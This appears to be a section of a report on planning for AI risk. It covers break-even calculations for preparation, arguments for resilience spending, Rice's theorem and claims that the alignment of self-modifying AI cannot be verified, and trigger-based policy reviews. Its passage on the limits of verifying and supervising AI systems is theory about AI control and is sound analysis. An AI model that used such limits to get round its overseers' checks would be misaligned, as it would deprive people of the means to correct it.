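A planner's credence in impossibility matters only if it could change a decision. Suppose that preparing for a milestone costs 1 unit, the milestone would cause a loss of 100 units, and preparation would prevent a tenth of that loss. Suppose also that the trend forecast is a 60% chance of the milestone arriving, before allowing for the planner's credence c that it is impossible. Preparation then saves an expected 0.6 × (1 − c) × 10 units, which is more than it costs as long as c is below about 83%. If c is 10%, the expected saving is 5.4 units.

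The break-even point depends heavily on the other inputs.

| Change to the example | Preparing pays if credence in impossibility is below |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| The trend forecast is 20% | 50% |
| Preparation costs 3 | 50% |
| Preparation averts a fiftieth of the loss | 17% |
| The loss is 1,000 | 98% |
| The trend forecast is 20% and preparation averts a fiftieth | It never pays |

The same rule applies to all these cases. If each unit spent on preparation is expected to save R units, assuming AGI is possible, then preparation breaks even when the credence in impossibility is 1 − 1/R. A 10% credence should therefore change a planner's decision only when R is between 1 and 1.11, and a 30% credence only when R is between 1 and 1.43. Planners would usually do better to find out how much of the loss preparation can avert, which may be much less certain than whether AGI is possible.

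### The case for spending the money elsewhere

Sarma and colleagues set out the case against giving short timelines too much weight. Resources spent on a speculative risk can't go to present problems. Hasty regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source development and hold back defensive uses of AI. Planners easily underrate these harms because nobody can count the research that never started.

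They also warn that an appeal to unequal losses can justify almost any level of spending. If the loss in the example is a billion instead of 100, the break-even credence is 99.999998%, and no realistic level of doubt about AI would be enough to rule out preparing. The decision then depends on the guessed size of the loss. An opponent could guess that preparing would do equally great harm, such as early regulation helping to create a permanent monopoly, and get the opposite answer.

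Even when preparation saves more than it costs, another measure may save more. Suppose that improving hospitals' cyber-defences also costs 1 and saves 4 whether or not the milestone arrives. Preparing for the milestone saves more only if 6 × (1 − c) is greater than 4, so the break-even credence falls from 83% to 33%. A planner choosing between the two should therefore switch to cyber-defences if their credence rises from 10% to 40%.

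Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, favour policies like the hospital defences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They recommend resilience, including better defences, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, because it helps under many views of AI's future. They fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Sarma and colleagues also prioritise investments that are useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems. But a policy that helps in every scenario may still do too little in the worst one, so a planner who expects very large losses may also need policies designed for that scenario.

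Some of the danger doesn't depend on AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. If a preparation saves more than it costs by preventing accidents with ordinary AI, it is worth buying even for someone who is certain that AGI is impossible.

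### Impossibility results that favour caution

Some impossibility results suggest that AI will be hard to control, and they deserve the same scrutiny as those that suggest AI will stay weak. Many of them depend on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

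A checker that could tell whether any program's behaviour is safe could also solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Suppose a program with no output counts as safe, and let U be an unsafe program. To find out whether a program P ever stops, we could run the checker on a new program that first runs P, without showing its output, and then behaves like U. The new program is unsafe if P stops and safe if it doesn't, because it then never produces any output. If having no output counts as unsafe, the same proof works with a safe program in place of U.

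Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends this to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the system's next change to itself. Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AGI supervise the first doesn't solve the problem, because the supervisor would be just as hard to verify. The paper concludes that an AI can't both be fully general and have a lasting, algorithmic certificate of safety.

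The theorems are sound, but they concern methods that would work for all programs, and a developer has to check only one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorems allow one fixed system to be verified at one moment, though the computation may be infeasible. Rice's theorem also rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is never wrong. A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" can avoid every error, and a regulator can refuse to license any system the checker can't approve.

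Engineers can also design a program to be easy to check. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C code, does what its specification requires. Anyone who used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could ever verify a complicated program would have ruled out this proof too.

A 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues would restrict advanced AI to designs that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this helps with only one configuration at a time, while a self-modifying system may move to another, and no procedure can certify all finite configurations. A developer could still require a new proof or test before each change and block any change that fails. This would limit the system's freedom to improve itself, which is the trade-off in Gumbau Mezquita's result.

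Today's models are still hard to verify. Developers train them instead of writing them line by line, and nobody has a full specification of safe behaviour or a practical way to prove that a large model meets one. This is a strong reason for caution, but the limit is practical, and the evidence for it comes from engineering.

A planner who dismisses Landgrebe and Smith because no milestone requires a guarantee can't then cite Rice's theorem as proof that AI will be dangerous. Limits on guarantees do matter more for safety than for capability. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe safety as a search for worst-case guarantees against an ideal adversary. An employer may accept occasional faults, but a single failure could be too many in a system that controls a power grid. The bridge premise still fails, however, because a developer may be able to give a guarantee for one carefully designed program.

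The pessimistic results about control also conflict with the sceptical ones about capability. Brcic and Yampolskiy assume that intelligent behaviour is computable, which Gödel-based arguments deny. Someone who is 90% sure that no program can be generally intelligent can give at most a 10% chance to a disaster caused by a generally intelligent program.

In the cost calculation, the limits on verification affect the share of the loss that preparation averts. That share is zero if the preparation is a universal safety checker, but Rice's theorem is no reason to lower it if the preparation consists of testing, containing and monitoring each system.

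### Planning by triggers

Planners can also avoid relying on a single forecast by agreeing in advance which observable events will make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such events: AI systems completing several-week software projects unaided, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happens, planners should revise the assumptions behind long timelines.

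A trigger has to come early enough for the response to be ready. Suppose a preparation takes two years and has to be in place when time horizons reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 100-fold in two years, so the trigger should be about 20 hours. METR's November measurement of 27 hours is already above that. If horizons instead double every 196 days, as they have on average since 2019, they grow about 13-fold in two years, and the trigger should be about 150 hours. A planner who doesn't know which rate will last can start the slowest parts of the preparation now and leave the rest for the 150-hour trigger.

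Policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what a model can do before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. They would tie support for displaced workers to changes in jobs, wages and productivity, but governments would have to build the benefit systems and set aside the money years earlier. Research funding would continue regardless of the forecasts.

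Planners also have reason to be wary of tripwires that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks that were meant to stay hard for years, yet no single achievement changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what it means once a system crosses it. A reasonable compromise is to commit to a review instead of a particular measure. For example, a named body could be required to report within 60 days of the trigger and to publish its reasons if it recommended no change.

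A plan of this kind can suit people who disagree about impossibility. A sceptic who is 95% confident that the milestone in the earlier example is impossible would give it a 3% probability, so preparing now would cost 1 and save only 0.3 on average. If the milestone could come only after a trigger, and followed the trigger half the time, the trigger would have a 6% chance of occurring. If preparing at that stage would still avert a loss of 5, it would save 2.5 on average, or 1.5 after its cost. Watching for the trigger would therefore be worth up to 6% of 1.5, or 0.09, even to the sceptic.
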